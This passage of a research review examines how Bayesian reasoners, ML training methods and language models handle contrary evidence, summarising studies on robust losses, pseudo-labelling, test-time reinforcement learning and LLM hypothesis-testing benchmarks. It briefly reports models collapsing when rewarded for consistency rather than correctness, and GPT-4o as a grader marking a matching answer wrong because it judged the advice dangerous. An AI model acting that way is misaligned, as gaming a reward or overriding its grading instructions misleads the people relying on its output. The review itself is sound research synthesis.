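The main objection is that a correct Bayesian reasoner cannot get trapped. If someone is 99% sure that a dog is dangerous, calm behaviour that is four times as likely from a safe dog should lower the odds of danger from 99:1 to about 25:1. Even a very strong prior cannot turn evidence against a belief into evidence for it. If fear grows after a calm encounter, the reasoner must be making a mistake. Proponents accept that the brain's method can't be fully Bayesian, but the original account did not identify the mistake.

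Double updating is a good candidate. After seeing the calm dog, the person has an impression that it is dangerous, at odds of about 25 to 1. This impression already includes the prior. If they treat it as a new observation and multiply it by the original odds of 99 to 1, they get about 2,450 to 1. In general, if the odds in favour of a belief are O and an observation counts L to 1 against it, double updating gives:

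**odds after = O × O ÷ L**

The belief therefore grows whenever O is greater than L. On this account, whether a prior is trapped depends on the strength of the evidence. At odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the belief, evidence of 4 to 1 against it strengthens it, but evidence of 1,000 to 1 against it lowers the odds to about 10 to 1.

The result also depends on whether the person reads observations separately or together. Suppose four independent signs each favor the dog being friendly by 4:1. If the person updates after each one, the fear grows stronger. Taken together, the signs favor friendliness by 256:1, which is enough to lower the odds that the dog is dangerous from 99:1 to about 38:1, even with double updating. The person is still far too afraid, since correct updating would give 28% confidence that the dog is dangerous, but the belief has moved in the right direction. This is a reason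 to keep the original observations, and not only the impressions they left.

Another reply is that real reasoners have limited precision. Suppose someone can only remember their confidence to the nearest whole percent. They start at 99% and receive an observation that counts 1.2 to 1 against their belief. Their confidence should fall to 98.8%, which rounds back to 99%, and the same thing happens with the next observation. After twenty of these, their confidence should be 72%, but it is still 99%. They may not even notice evidence this weak. A person who considers polar bears impossible in the local woods has no reason to look closely at something white on the ground.

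Reasoners can also lack the right hypothesis. Nobody can consider every possible explanation, so people tend to look for new ones only when their current ones do badly. Someone whose only explanation is "there are no polar bears here, but people make a lot of false reports" can account tolerably well for each new sighting, so they never work out how much the sightings favour the hypothesis that the bears are real. One objection to this account of phobias is that fixed views can become easier to question after a long quiet period, which suggests that people sometimes avoid a frightening alternative rather than fail to think of it.

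Rounding and missing hypotheses can explain why a belief doesn't change after contrary evidence, but they don't easily explain why it would grow stronger. That requires something like misreading or double updating.

### Sources that attack their rivals

*Interpretive Blindness* (Asher and Hunter, 2021) describes a trap for people who learn about a subject only from what others tell them. Because they can't check the facts themselves, they must judge a report and its source together. They find a report more believable if they trust its source, and they trust a source more if they find its reports believable.

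In Asher and Hunter's example, a learner gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that a source is trustworthy and 0.4 to the alternative. The source's reports have a probability of 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second. Each report therefore multiplies the odds that the source is trustworthy by 4, and the learner's confidence in it rises from 60% to 86%, then 96%, then 99%. Asher and Hunter point out that confidence can rise this way even if the source only repeats itself.

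That part of the result depends on a questionable calculation. An untrustworthy source would also repeat itself, so a repetition is about equally likely either way and should leave the odds unchanged. The learner applies Bayes' rule, but with the wrong likelihoods. Asher and Hunter also suppose that the learner comes to disbelieve whatever the source leaves out as strongly as it trusts the source. A learner with both habits eventually gives no weight to any other source, so it can't learn anything that only other sources report.

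Asher and Hunter argue that judging sources by higher standards, such as whether their predictions come true, fails if the testimony is *argumentatively complete*. Such testimony eventually produces an attack on every rival source and on every standard that would favour one. Their example is a skilled climate-change denier who can always find some way to undercut a careful scientific argument.

They describe persuading such a learner as a game. An investigator proposes that the learner should trust a rival source. The learner can accept, or reply with a reason for rejecting that source. The investigator then offers a reason to doubt the reply, and so on. The investigator has no strategy that guarantees success, because the trusted source eventually supplies an answer to every argument. If the learner accepts, the investigator knows that persuasion is possible, but no finite series of rejections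 can establish that it is impossible, because the learner might still accept the next argument.

This result depends on what Asher and Hunter call the "knowledge first" assumption, that the learner accepts a new way of judging sources only if they have no argument against it. Any argument from the source, however poor, is therefore enough to block the new way. Asher and Hunter consider this assumption the weak point, and replace it with a rule that the learner discounts attacks on rivals when the source making them benefits. The investigator can then always succeed, as long as the learner has not already absorbed too much of the source's testimony. The rule resembles Mayo's requirement that an auxiliary assumption pass a test that doesn't rely on the hypothesis it protects.

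The proof therefore shows that one rule for handling objections is dangerous, not that Bayesian learners in general are helpless. As evidence that real audiences behave this way, Asher and Hunter cite only news reports about conspiracy theories and partisan media. They also acknowledge that people do leave such groups, often for reasons unrelated to evidence.

### When stability pays

These models describe how a false belief can persist, but they mostly don't explain why a learner would start protecting its beliefs. Dolgikh looks for the cause in the balance between the learner's rewards for stability and for adaptation. In the simplest version, the learner subtracts the reward for adaptation from the reward for stability, and a higher result makes it more inclined to keep its model unchanged.

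Dolgikh describes three scenarios in which the reward for stability can become too strong. In "success saturation", a learner's predictions keep coming true because its environment isn't changing. The learner wrongly concludes that it succeeds because it leaves its model alone, so the reward for stability grows with each correct prediction. Adaptation earns little reward because there is little novelty. When the environment changes, the learner is slow to respond. In another scenario, a learner attributes its success to its own superiority. In the third, it senses that its model is fragile and reinterprets evidence to protect it. Dolgikh recommends that designers keep some capacity for adaptation active even when conditions are stable.

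Dolgikh's model is conceptual, supported by a review of existing findings but no new experiment. It doesn't specify exactly how the two rewards combine, so it gives no threshold like Rabin and Schrag's, and its scenarios are broad enough to fit many kinds of stubbornness. Success saturation could still be tested by comparing two learners who have equal confidence in the same hypothesis and equal reason to expect change, but only one of whom has a long record of success. If Dolgikh is right, the learner with that record should respond less to the same contrary evidence.

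## How does machine-learning training discard contrary examples?

Standard neural network training does not reward the kind of stability Dolgikh describes. It makes its largest corrections on the examples the network gets most confidently wrong. Most resistance to contrary data comes from methods engineers add on purpose, because large datasets contain wrong labels and a network trained to match every label will learn the mistakes too.

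### How a network learns from one example

Suppose a network sorts photographs of skin into "harmless" and "cancer", and one photograph carries the label "cancer". Training on it takes four steps:

1. The network calculates a score for "cancer" from the photograph.
2. A formula turns the score into p, the probability that the network gives to the recorded label.
3. A *loss function* turns p into a penalty, which is larger when p is lower.
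4. The training program calculates how fast the penalty would fall if the score rose slightly. It then changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in proportion to this rate.

The rate in step 4 is the correction to the score. Most classifiers use a loss function called *cross-entropy*, for which the penalty is −ln p. A small rise in p lowers this penalty at a rate of 1 ÷ p, and a small rise in the score increases p at a rate of p × (1 − p). Multiplying the two gives:

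**correction under cross-entropy = 1 − p**

When an example is labelled "cancer", the correction is only 0.01 if the network already gives that label a probability of 0.99, but it rises to 0.99, almost the largest possible, if the probability is 0.01. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) point out in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* that cross-entropy therefore gives the most weight to examples whose labels disagree with the network's predictions.

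*Absolute error* sets the penalty at 1 − p instead. This penalty falls at a constant rate as p rises, so only the second factor remains:

**correction under absolute error = p × (1 − p)**

When p is 0.01, the correction under absolute error is about 0.01, a hundredth of the correction under cross-entropy. If the model trained on this one photograph repeatedly, with the score rising by exactly the correction each time, raising p from 1% to more than 50% would take 6 repetitions with cross-entropy and about 110 with absolute error.

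### Discounting surprising labels

The large corrections cause problems when labels are wrong. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify images of bowel tissue after corrupting half of the labels at random. With cross-entropy, accuracy on new images peaked at 94% but had fallen to 52% by the end of training, when the network had learned many of the wrong labels.

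Absolute error resists this because it favours the more common label. Suppose many photographs look alike, and 70% of them are labelled "harmless" and 30% "cancer". Under cross-entropy, the network settles at a probability of 70% for "harmless". At that point each "cancer" label produces a correction of 0.7 and each "harmless" label one of 0.3, so the total corrections in each direction balance. Under absolute error, both labels produce corrections of the same size, so the more common label always has the larger total effect, and the network moves towards complete certainty that such photographs are harmless.

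That result is right if the 30% were labelling mistakes, but if they were real cancers that look harmless, the network now assigns full probability to a false conclusion.

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that absolute error is robust to wrong labels. In the simplest case, the wrong labels are spread evenly across the other classes, and the correct label is still the most common. The network with the lowest absolute error on the corrupted labels then also has the lowest absolute error on the correct labels. Human labeling mistakes are rarely so even, since people tend to confuse similar things.

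*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) tested two newer loss functions that discount surprising labels further. *Piecewise-zero loss* ignores an example if the network gives its label a probability at or below a cut-off. *Blurry loss* produces a negative correction for very improbable labels, which trains the network against them. The table shows the corrections for typical settings.

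| Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | Absolute error | Piecewise-zero (cut-off 0.1) | Blurry (exponent 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Absolute error is a borderline case of counterevidence suppression, because a confident network changes equally little whether a label agrees or disagrees with its prediction. Piecewise-zero loss is a clear case, because the network learns nothing from a strongly contrary label but still learns from one that agrees. Blurry loss goes further, because a strongly contrary label reinforces the network's existing prediction.

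Neither of these losses works well from the start of training. A new network gives a low probability to almost every label, so piecewise-zero loss could discard most of the data. Pellegrino and colleagues therefore trained with cross-entropy first, and found that one pass through the data was best before switching to piecewise-zero loss. What the network learns in that pass affects which labels count afterwards.

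Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, measured how discounting surprising examples affects what a network learns. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave 40% of the training images wrong labels. A network trained with cross-entropy learned 75% of the wrong labels and 96% of the correct ones. With absolute error, which discounts surprising examples, it learned 8% of the wrong labels but only 74% of the correct ones.

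Absolute error can do much more harm when the labels are good. Zhang and Sabuncu trained networks on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, without adding any wrong labels. With absolute error, accuracy never rose above 38.3% in 2,000 passes through the data, while with cross-entropy it reached 39.9% after seven passes.

Better-designed losses reduce this problem. Wang and colleagues modified absolute error to give relatively more weight to labels to which the network assigns a probability near one half. A network trained with this loss learned 93% of the correct labels and 6.5% of the wrong ones. However, *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained with well-known robust losses often improve quickly and then gradually learn the wrong labels.

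### Dropping the examples that fit worst

*Small-loss selection* removes the examples with the highest penalties from training. Networks usually learn common patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, so a high penalty early in training often means a wrong label. In Co-teaching, a well-known version, two networks train together, and each picks the lowest-penalty examples in every batch for the other to train on.

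A correct label on an unusual example also produces a high penalty. Ma and colleagues measured the effect on rare classes using photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, one much larger than the rest. They gave about 20% of the training images wrong labels, choosing ones to which a trained network assigned a fairly high probability. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled images of the largest class, but early in training it discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes, and its accuracy on those classes was zero.

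Across all seven classes, Co-teaching reached 73% accuracy, compared with 80% for plain cross-entropy. With half of the labels wrong, Co-teaching was more accurate, at 66% compared with 55%. But it still did worse than cross-entropy on most of the classes, and led overall because it did better on the largest one.

A further comparison suggests that rarity itself is the problem. On the bowel-tissue images, whose classes are similar in size, Co-teaching beat cross-entropy in every class when 20% of the labels were wrong. The researchers then removed images until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. Co-teaching still had higher overall accuracy, but it did worse than cross-entropy on the rare classes.

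Removing a single high-penalty example can be reasonable even when removing all of them does harm. Suppose that 95 of every 100 high-penalty examples are mislabeled and the other 5 are correctly labeled rare cases. Removing any one of the 100 is the right choice 95% of the time, but removing them all leaves the network with no rare cases to learn from, so such cases will keep producing high penalties. The method rejects an auxiliary assumption, that the label is correct, only when the label contradicts the network.

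The selection can also narrow as training goes on. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) tracked it on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. At one threshold, the share of kept examples with correct labels rose from 62% after 10 passes through the data to 79% after 60, while the share of all correctly labelled examples that the method kept fell from 41% to 18%.

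Researchers have looked beyond the size of the penalty for ways to tell rare cases from mistakes. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) tracks how the network's confidence in each class changes during training. Confidence in a correct label typically rises faster than confidence in any other class, even while the penalty is still high.

*Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) checks labels against separate representations of each type of data, such as image and text. In a food dataset with half of the labels wrong, it kept 56% of the correctly labelled examples that had above-median penalties and lost the other 44%. Exactly one representation supported the label for 92% of those retained examples, so the second source of information was valuable.

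Another option is to flag suspicious labels for an expert to check. Pellegrino and colleagues designed their losses partly for this purpose, and note that missing a wrong label is then usually worse than flagging a few correct ones. Checking a correct label takes some of the expert's time, but the example stays in the dataset.

### Training on the model's own answers

Small-loss selection removes labels that differ from the network's predictions. Engineers use another method, *pseudo-labelling*, when most of their examples have no label. They train a network on the labelled examples, use it to predict labels for the rest, and then train it on those predictions as if they were correct. A wrong prediction becomes a training label, which makes the network more confident in the mistake and more likely to repeat it.

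Machine-learning researchers call this confirmation bias. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured its effect on CIFAR-10 with only 500 or 4,000 labelled images and tested two remedies. The first, *mixup*, trains the network on blends of two images with labels blended in the same proportions, such as 70% cat and 30% dog, which makes its predictions less confident. The second guarantees at least 16 images with real labels in every batch of 100, whereas an ordinary batch contains about one when only 500 images are labelled.

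| Method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With at least 16 real labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

In a separate test with similar settings, networks trained only on the labelled images had an error of about 44% with 500 labels and 19% with 4,000. Basic pseudo-labelling therefore seems to have helped when the network started with enough real labels and hurt when it started with few. How well the remedies worked also depended on the network's design. With 500 labels, the same combination of remedies reached 13.7% error on one network and 29.5% on another.

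Later methods mostly use confidence thresholds, so the network trains only on its high-confidence predictions. This removes many mistakes but not confident ones, and it discards examples near the boundary between classes. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) tries to recover those examples. It found that correcting their pseudo-labels was not enough by itself and could make performance worse. The largest gains came from both correcting the pseudo-labels and selecting which ones to use.

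Language models can develop the same problem through *test-time reinforcement learning*, in which a model trains on questions without known answers. The model answers each question many times. The program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that reached it. If that answer is wrong, the correct attempts receive no reward and become rarer in the next round.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote can fail. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour an unlikely answer. More attempts solve only the second problem. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct one 40% of the time, a vote among 5 attempts picks the wrong answer 68% of the time, and a vote among 65 picks it about 95% of the time.

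Even so, voting can improve a model considerably. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on majority votes raised one small model's accuracy from 7.7% to 15.8% on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The researchers then added an external check. A second model turned each solution into code, ran it, and compared the result with the proposed answer. Answers that passed received extra votes, and accuracy rose to 20.8%.

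The check helped least where the majority answer was usually right already. On the easiest problems in another mathematics test, it raised accuracy only from 95.0% to 95.2%. The check also requires a task where running code can expose a mistake.

Early progress can be misleading when a model trains on its own answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that models trained on their own most consistent answers initially did about as well as models trained on correct answers. With further training, they risked collapse, because they were rewarded for giving the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. The paper proposes stopping early as one remedy. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports more stable training when the reward doesn't come directly from the model's current answers.

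### Evidence that never arrives

A system that chooses its own actions can miss contrary evidence without misreading or discarding anything. A bank that uses a model to reject loan applicants never finds out which of them would have repaid. If the model underestimates how likely a group is to repay, its rejections prevent the repayments that would show the mistake. The bank soon sees evidence of the opposite mistake, because it lends to the group and some of those borrowers default.

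Such an error can become permanent. Suppose option A succeeds 50% of the time and option B 60% of the time. A system tries each three times, then always chooses the one with the higher success rate so far. The chance that B fails all three times is 6.4%, and the chance that A succeeds at least once is 87.5%, so the chance of both is 5.6%. In that case, the system never tries B again, because B's recorded success rate stays at zero while A's stays above zero.

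The system calculates these rates correctly, so changing the weight of the evidence would not help. Instead, the system has to occasionally try options it has rejected, for example by choosing at random in 5% of cases. The bank would then knowingly make some loans that the model predicts will lose money.

### Early data and resets

The order in which data arrive can also matter. In reinforcement learning, an agent stores the results of its own actions in a *replay buffer* and trains on them repeatedly. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that agents can fit their earliest experiences so closely that they learn less from later ones. It proposes periodically resetting the last few layers of the network to random values while keeping everything in the replay buffer.

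In one comparison, resetting layers of an agent and training them on its stored experiences raised its score from 0.380 to 0.478, averaged over the middle half of results. The uncertainty ranges did not overlap. The agent without resets also stored its experiences, so storage alone was not enough to get the full benefit of later evidence.

### When the new facts contradict the old ones

Language models can also adopt contrary facts too easily. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) studied how further training, as opposed to evidence in a prompt, changes a model's knowledge. The researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on 2,000 simple facts and then on 1,000 new ones that did not conflict with them. The model retained about 93% of the original 2,000.

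The researchers then trained the model on 1,000 statements contradicting the second set of facts. It learned 99% of the contradictions, but its accuracy on the original 2,000 facts fell to 18%, although none of the contradictions concerned them. In a separate run, training on just ten contradictions reduced this accuracy to 11%.

Longer training may partly explain why contradictions damaged unrelated knowledge, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause. The model needed about twice as many passes to learn contradictions as to learn new facts, which gave its weights more opportunity to change. However, the damage also occurred with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, when the settings were the same for both kinds of fact. It occurred even though the models had trouble learning the contradictions. The pattern also appeared in two larger models, the biggest with six billion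 parameters, which is small by current standards.

People seem to be more selective about which beliefs they revise. In *Theory protection*, Spicer, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) taught participants that an outcome followed a cue, A. They then showed A together with B, a cue whose effect was uncertain, and no outcome followed. Many theories of learning predict that people will revise their view of A more than their view of B, because A had led them to expect the outcome. In all four experiments, participants learned more about B.

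This protects the established belief about A, but it may be a reasonable way to divide the blame. Gershman's calculation also counts a failed prediction most heavily against whichever assumption was less certain at the start.

Clemente and colleagues tried a rough equivalent in GPT-2 small, changing only the neurons that earlier training had used least. The model learned new facts this way and retained more than 98% of the original ones. But when the researchers changed 8,000 little-used neurons to teach it 1,000 contradictions, it learned only 28% of them and retained only 22% of the original facts.

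One proposal is to detect contradictions before training changes any weights. Simple classifiers sorted statements into familiar, new and contradictory, using measurements of the network's internal activity and of the corrections that training would make. The classifiers were right 95% of the time for a model with only its original training and 99.5% of the time for one that had just learned the familiar facts. Real information may be harder to sort, because the new statements in this test were about invented people and places and the contradictions were simple.

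A system that detects a contradiction still needs a way to handle it. Clemente and colleagues suggest keeping both the old and new claims with their context, as people do when they remember that astronomers once classified Pluto as a planet and later changed the definition. They did not build or test a model that does this.

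## Do language models look for evidence against their own guesses?

Most contrary evidence reaches a language model after training, in a conversation or in the result of a test the model chose. The model therefore has to seek tests that could prove its guess wrong and revise its answer when a result does.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, tested models' ability to interpret evidence separately from their ability to collect it. They asked 13 models to run experiments on a limited budget to find which variables directly affect an outcome. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, the results of well-controlled experiments, it identified the right variables in 14 of 15 cases. In another test, they showed it the causal diagram and asked it only to measure the effects, but it ran no controlled experiment in any of 15 attempts. The researchers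 attributed 94.5% of errors across all the models to drawing a conclusion before collecting adequate evidence.

That percentage partly reflects the scoring method. An agent that never tests a variable cannot misread the result, so its failure counts as a missing test. Collecting too little evidence also differs from collecting evidence that favours a guess.

Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar split among ten models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, all from 2026. The models had five experiments to identify which of 20 mechanisms drove a simulated chemical reaction. Weaker models often kept an accurate list of the mechanisms that still fitted the data, but were worse at designing an experiment to distinguish between them and at predicting what each would produce. Keeping the list was easier because software fitted every mechanism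 to the data and reported the scores. Two chemistry experts' ratings supported the finding about prediction more consistently than the one about design.

### Wason's number task

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. After each triple, they learned whether it fitted. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", but people tended to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers increasing by two". They then proposed triples like 8-10-12, which fitted both the guess and the rule. Only 6 people were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 eventually found it. Those 6 had proposed an average of 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for people whose first announcement was wrong.

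*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts Wason's task for language models. The model sees a triple, states a guess, proposes a new triple, learns whether it fits the hidden rule, and guesses again, for up to 45 turns. A program checks whether each proposed triple fits the model's latest guess (a *compatible* test) or violates it (an *incompatible* test). As in Wason's experiment, a low ratio of incompatible to compatible tests counts as confirmation bias.

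The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. They ran three both with and without "thinking", a mode in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, for a total of 11 configurations. Success rates over 80 games ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 11 configurations proposed more compatible tests than incompatible ones. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and configurations with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

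Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts adapted from methods psychologists had developed for people. *Think-in-Opposites* has the model pick a property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. *Dual-Goal* has it look for two rules, one called DAX for triples that fit and one called MED for those that don't. The feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no, so a triple that breaks the DAX rule serves as a positive example of the MED rule.

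The researchers report that the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the averages for the six thinking configurations, but the averages for the other five are different.

| Prompt | Average success with thinking | Average success without thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 42% | 19% |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 13% |

With thinking mode off, the Dual-Goal prompt lowered the success rate most for Qwen3-32B, from 33% to 10%, and Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing from either prompt.

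More disconfirming tests may not explain the whole gain. Think-in-Opposites raised the success rate of one thinking model, QwQ-32B, from 50% to 59%, while its ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37. The prompts also made most of the thinking models write more before each move, which could improve results by itself.

The researchers also trained Qwen3 models to propose tests this way without the prompt, using moves the same models had made under Think-in-Opposites. The trained models did better on a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine, but prompting them directly on that puzzle worked better still.

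Some of the benefit carried over to mathematics. When a model's answer was wrong, the researchers told it so and let it try again, up to five times. The trained Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the AIME 2025 competition problems, compared with 33% for the original model. Qwen3-32B's gain, from 73% to 80%, was not statistically significant. Because the researchers told the model when it was wrong, the result concerns whether it will abandon a failed line of reasoning, not whether it looks for its own mistakes.

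### When a confirming test can refute

In 1987, the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected that proposing examples that fit a guess is not necessarily biased, because such a test can also refute the guess, depending on how the guess relates to the true rule.

| True rule | How the guess relates to it | A test that refutes the guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any increasing numbers | Too narrow | 1-2-3 breaks the guess, but the answer is yes |
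| Even numbers increasing by two, all below 10 | Too broad | 10-12-14 fits the guess, but the answer is no |
| Any three numbers below 10 | Partly overlaps | Either 1-2-3 or 10-12-14 |

In the first row, someone who proposes only triples that fit the guess will always hear "yes". In the second row, only a triple that fits the guess can refute it, so someone who followed the advice to seek disconfirmation by proposing triples that don't fit would never find out that the guess is wrong.

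Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, like Wason's. This only partly answers it. One of their rule sets contains "all odd" and "at least one multiple of 3", and each rule in a set takes a turn as the hidden one. If a model guesses "all odd" when the rule is "at least one multiple of 3", then 1-5-7 is a compatible test that refutes the guess, but it would still be counted in the ratio as a sign of bias.

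In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) based their version of the task on Klayman and Ha's distinction. The model sees three items from a narrow category, such as three vertebrates, while the hidden rule is a wider one, such as "animal", so its first guess is usually too narrow. The researchers also had a language model label how each guess related to the rule on every turn, so they could check whether a test had really refuted the guess.

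Almost all of the 12 models made guesses that were too narrow on more than half of their turns. Models that proposed more items outside their guess refuted that guess more often, with a correlation of 0.94. In this game, at least, the share of confirming tests is a good measure of how well a model searches.

The newer models in this experiment searched much better than those in *Failing to Falsify*. Only 27% of the tests from GPT-5.2-Chat, a model from late 2025, were ones it predicted would fit its guess, and it found the rule in 75% of games. For models without built-in reasoning, that share was between 66% and 82%, and the best of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, found the rule in 41% of games. The smallest models did poorly even with built-in reasoning; GPT-5-Nano found the rule in only 12% of games.

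Each model also refereed its own games, so some of its feedback was wrong. A human annotator checked samples of this feedback and found that most models were right in 85% to 95% of cases. The errors had no detectable effect on success. Many of the best models' failures came instead from considering the wrong kinds of rule. GPT-5.2-Chat, for example, did test its guesses, but in 92% of the games it lost, it had at some point guessed a rule about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a".

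### Changing an answer

An experimenter can measure revision separately by supplying the evidence. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) does this with *default reasoning*, which uses rules that hold unless something overrides them. In a simple example in the style of its tasks, a model would read that kitylus are normally deraw and that Atool is a kitylu. It should conclude that Atool is deraw, until a later message says that Atool is an exception. The words are invented so that a model can't answer from memory. Harder cases chain several rules, add irrelevant facts, or include one source that overrules another.

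After each message, the model answers yes, no or unknown. The researchers then take the turns on which its previous answer was yes and compare two accuracies:

**bias gap = accuracy when the new message supports the conclusion − accuracy when it defeats the conclusion**

The tests covered nine models from 2024 to 2026, one of them with and without thinking, on default reasoning and on similar tasks about categories and subcategories. The effect could be calculated for 19 combinations of model and task. Of these, 17 showed a statistically significant bias, although one of those biases was too small to matter. On default reasoning, GPT-5.1 (2025) had a gap of 0.94, because it answered correctly after only 3.5% of the messages that defeated its conclusion. Gemma-4-31B (2026) had a gap of 0.09.

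A gap this large is not enough to show that a model is biased towards its current belief. When a message supports a "yes", the right answer is still "yes", so a model that always repeated its last answer would score 100% on supporting messages and 0% on defeating ones. The clearest test would be to start models from "no" and give them evidence for "yes", but none of the experiment's five conditions does this. GPT-5.1 can change its answers, since its gap was only 0.25 on the tasks about categories. Its difficulty seems to be working out how an exception affects a chain of default rules.

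The researchers also asked whether each message had strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly said "weakened" for 95% of the defeating messages, yet gave the right yes-or-no answer after only 20% of them. Vallée-Tourangeau and Baker's students also noticed that their astronomers' record had changed but kept predicting comets. The wording may explain some of the mismatch, because in everyday speech a weakened conclusion can still be the most likely one.

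The order of the questions also matters. The models normally gave their yes-or-no answer first. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the message first, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on that question fell from 97% to 26%. Another Gemma model's bias gap rose from about zero to 0.26, so its apparent lack of bias on default reasoning had depended on the order of the questions.

### What thinking changes

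Both experiments tested Qwen3-32B, a model from 2025. In DERELAB, turning on thinking cut its gap on default reasoning from 0.67 to 0.01. In the number task, thinking raised its success but made its tests less disconfirming, and it had the same effects on the two smaller Qwen3 models.

| Model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Incompatible tests per compatible test, without thinking | The same, with thinking |
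| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

These results are consistent with each other if thinking mainly helps a model work out what follows from the evidence it already has. DERELAB supplies the evidence, so the model only has to reason from it. In the number task, even a confirming test rules out some rival rules. For example, a "yes" to 8-10-12 supports "even numbers increasing by two" and eliminates "three numbers below 10". A model that keeps track of which rules are still possible can often find the right one this way, though more slowly than with better tests.

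Thinking also seems to help models follow advice about testing. The two prompts from psychology produced significantly more disconfirming tests in the thinking configurations and no significant change in the others.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found that reasoning models mostly run more disconfirming tests, but the models they compared also differ in size and training. Switching thinking on and off in one model is a cleaner comparison. Thinking is also not always enough for good revision, since GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model and still had a gap of 0.67 on default reasoning.

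### Trained knowledge against supplied text

Often a model's existing belief comes from its training and the contrary evidence comes from a document in the prompt. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, studied what happens when the two conflict. They first established what each model believed by asking it in several ways, then gave it a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. The models included several small open ones and, in a later revision of the paper, GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

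On tasks that required GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, it was about 31 percentage points less accurate when the passage absurdly contradicted its belief than when the passage agreed with it. On tasks that required it to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it was right 89% of the time when the passage agreed with its belief, 34% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 72% when the contradiction was absurd.

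So the same model relied on the wrong source both when it should have used the text and when it should have used its memory. This is mostly a failure to follow instructions rather than to weigh evidence, because the instructions specified which source to use. Telling a model to trust a document therefore won't reliably make it do so.

In another task, the models received one passage supporting each side and had to report that the two disagreed. GPT-5.2 scored 60 out of 100 when the contradicting passage was plausible and 67 when it was absurd. Agents that keep their own notes face the same problem when two notes conflict.

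A model's beliefs can also affect how it grades answers. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage about toothache recommended motor oil. GPT-4o had to judge whether an answer based on the passage matched the expected answer, which was only that people can treat toothache at home. The answer did match, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, asked models to combine a false premise with their trained knowledge. For example, a model might be told to suppose that heavy rain causes deserts to expand, then asked whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. When the premise contradicted their trained knowledge, GPT-4o and GPT-5 fell to around 50% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, the level expected from guessing. When the premise agreed with it, they scored at least 90%.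 Training GPT-4o on 160 examples helped considerably with premises that were new but not contradictory, and only marginally with contradictory ones.

A model that answers from ordinary knowledge when given a false premise has not ignored evidence, because the premise is only a supposition. The ability to reason from such a premise still matters for testing hypotheses, because working out what a rival hypothesis predicts means assuming something one believes to be false.

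### Giving way without evidence

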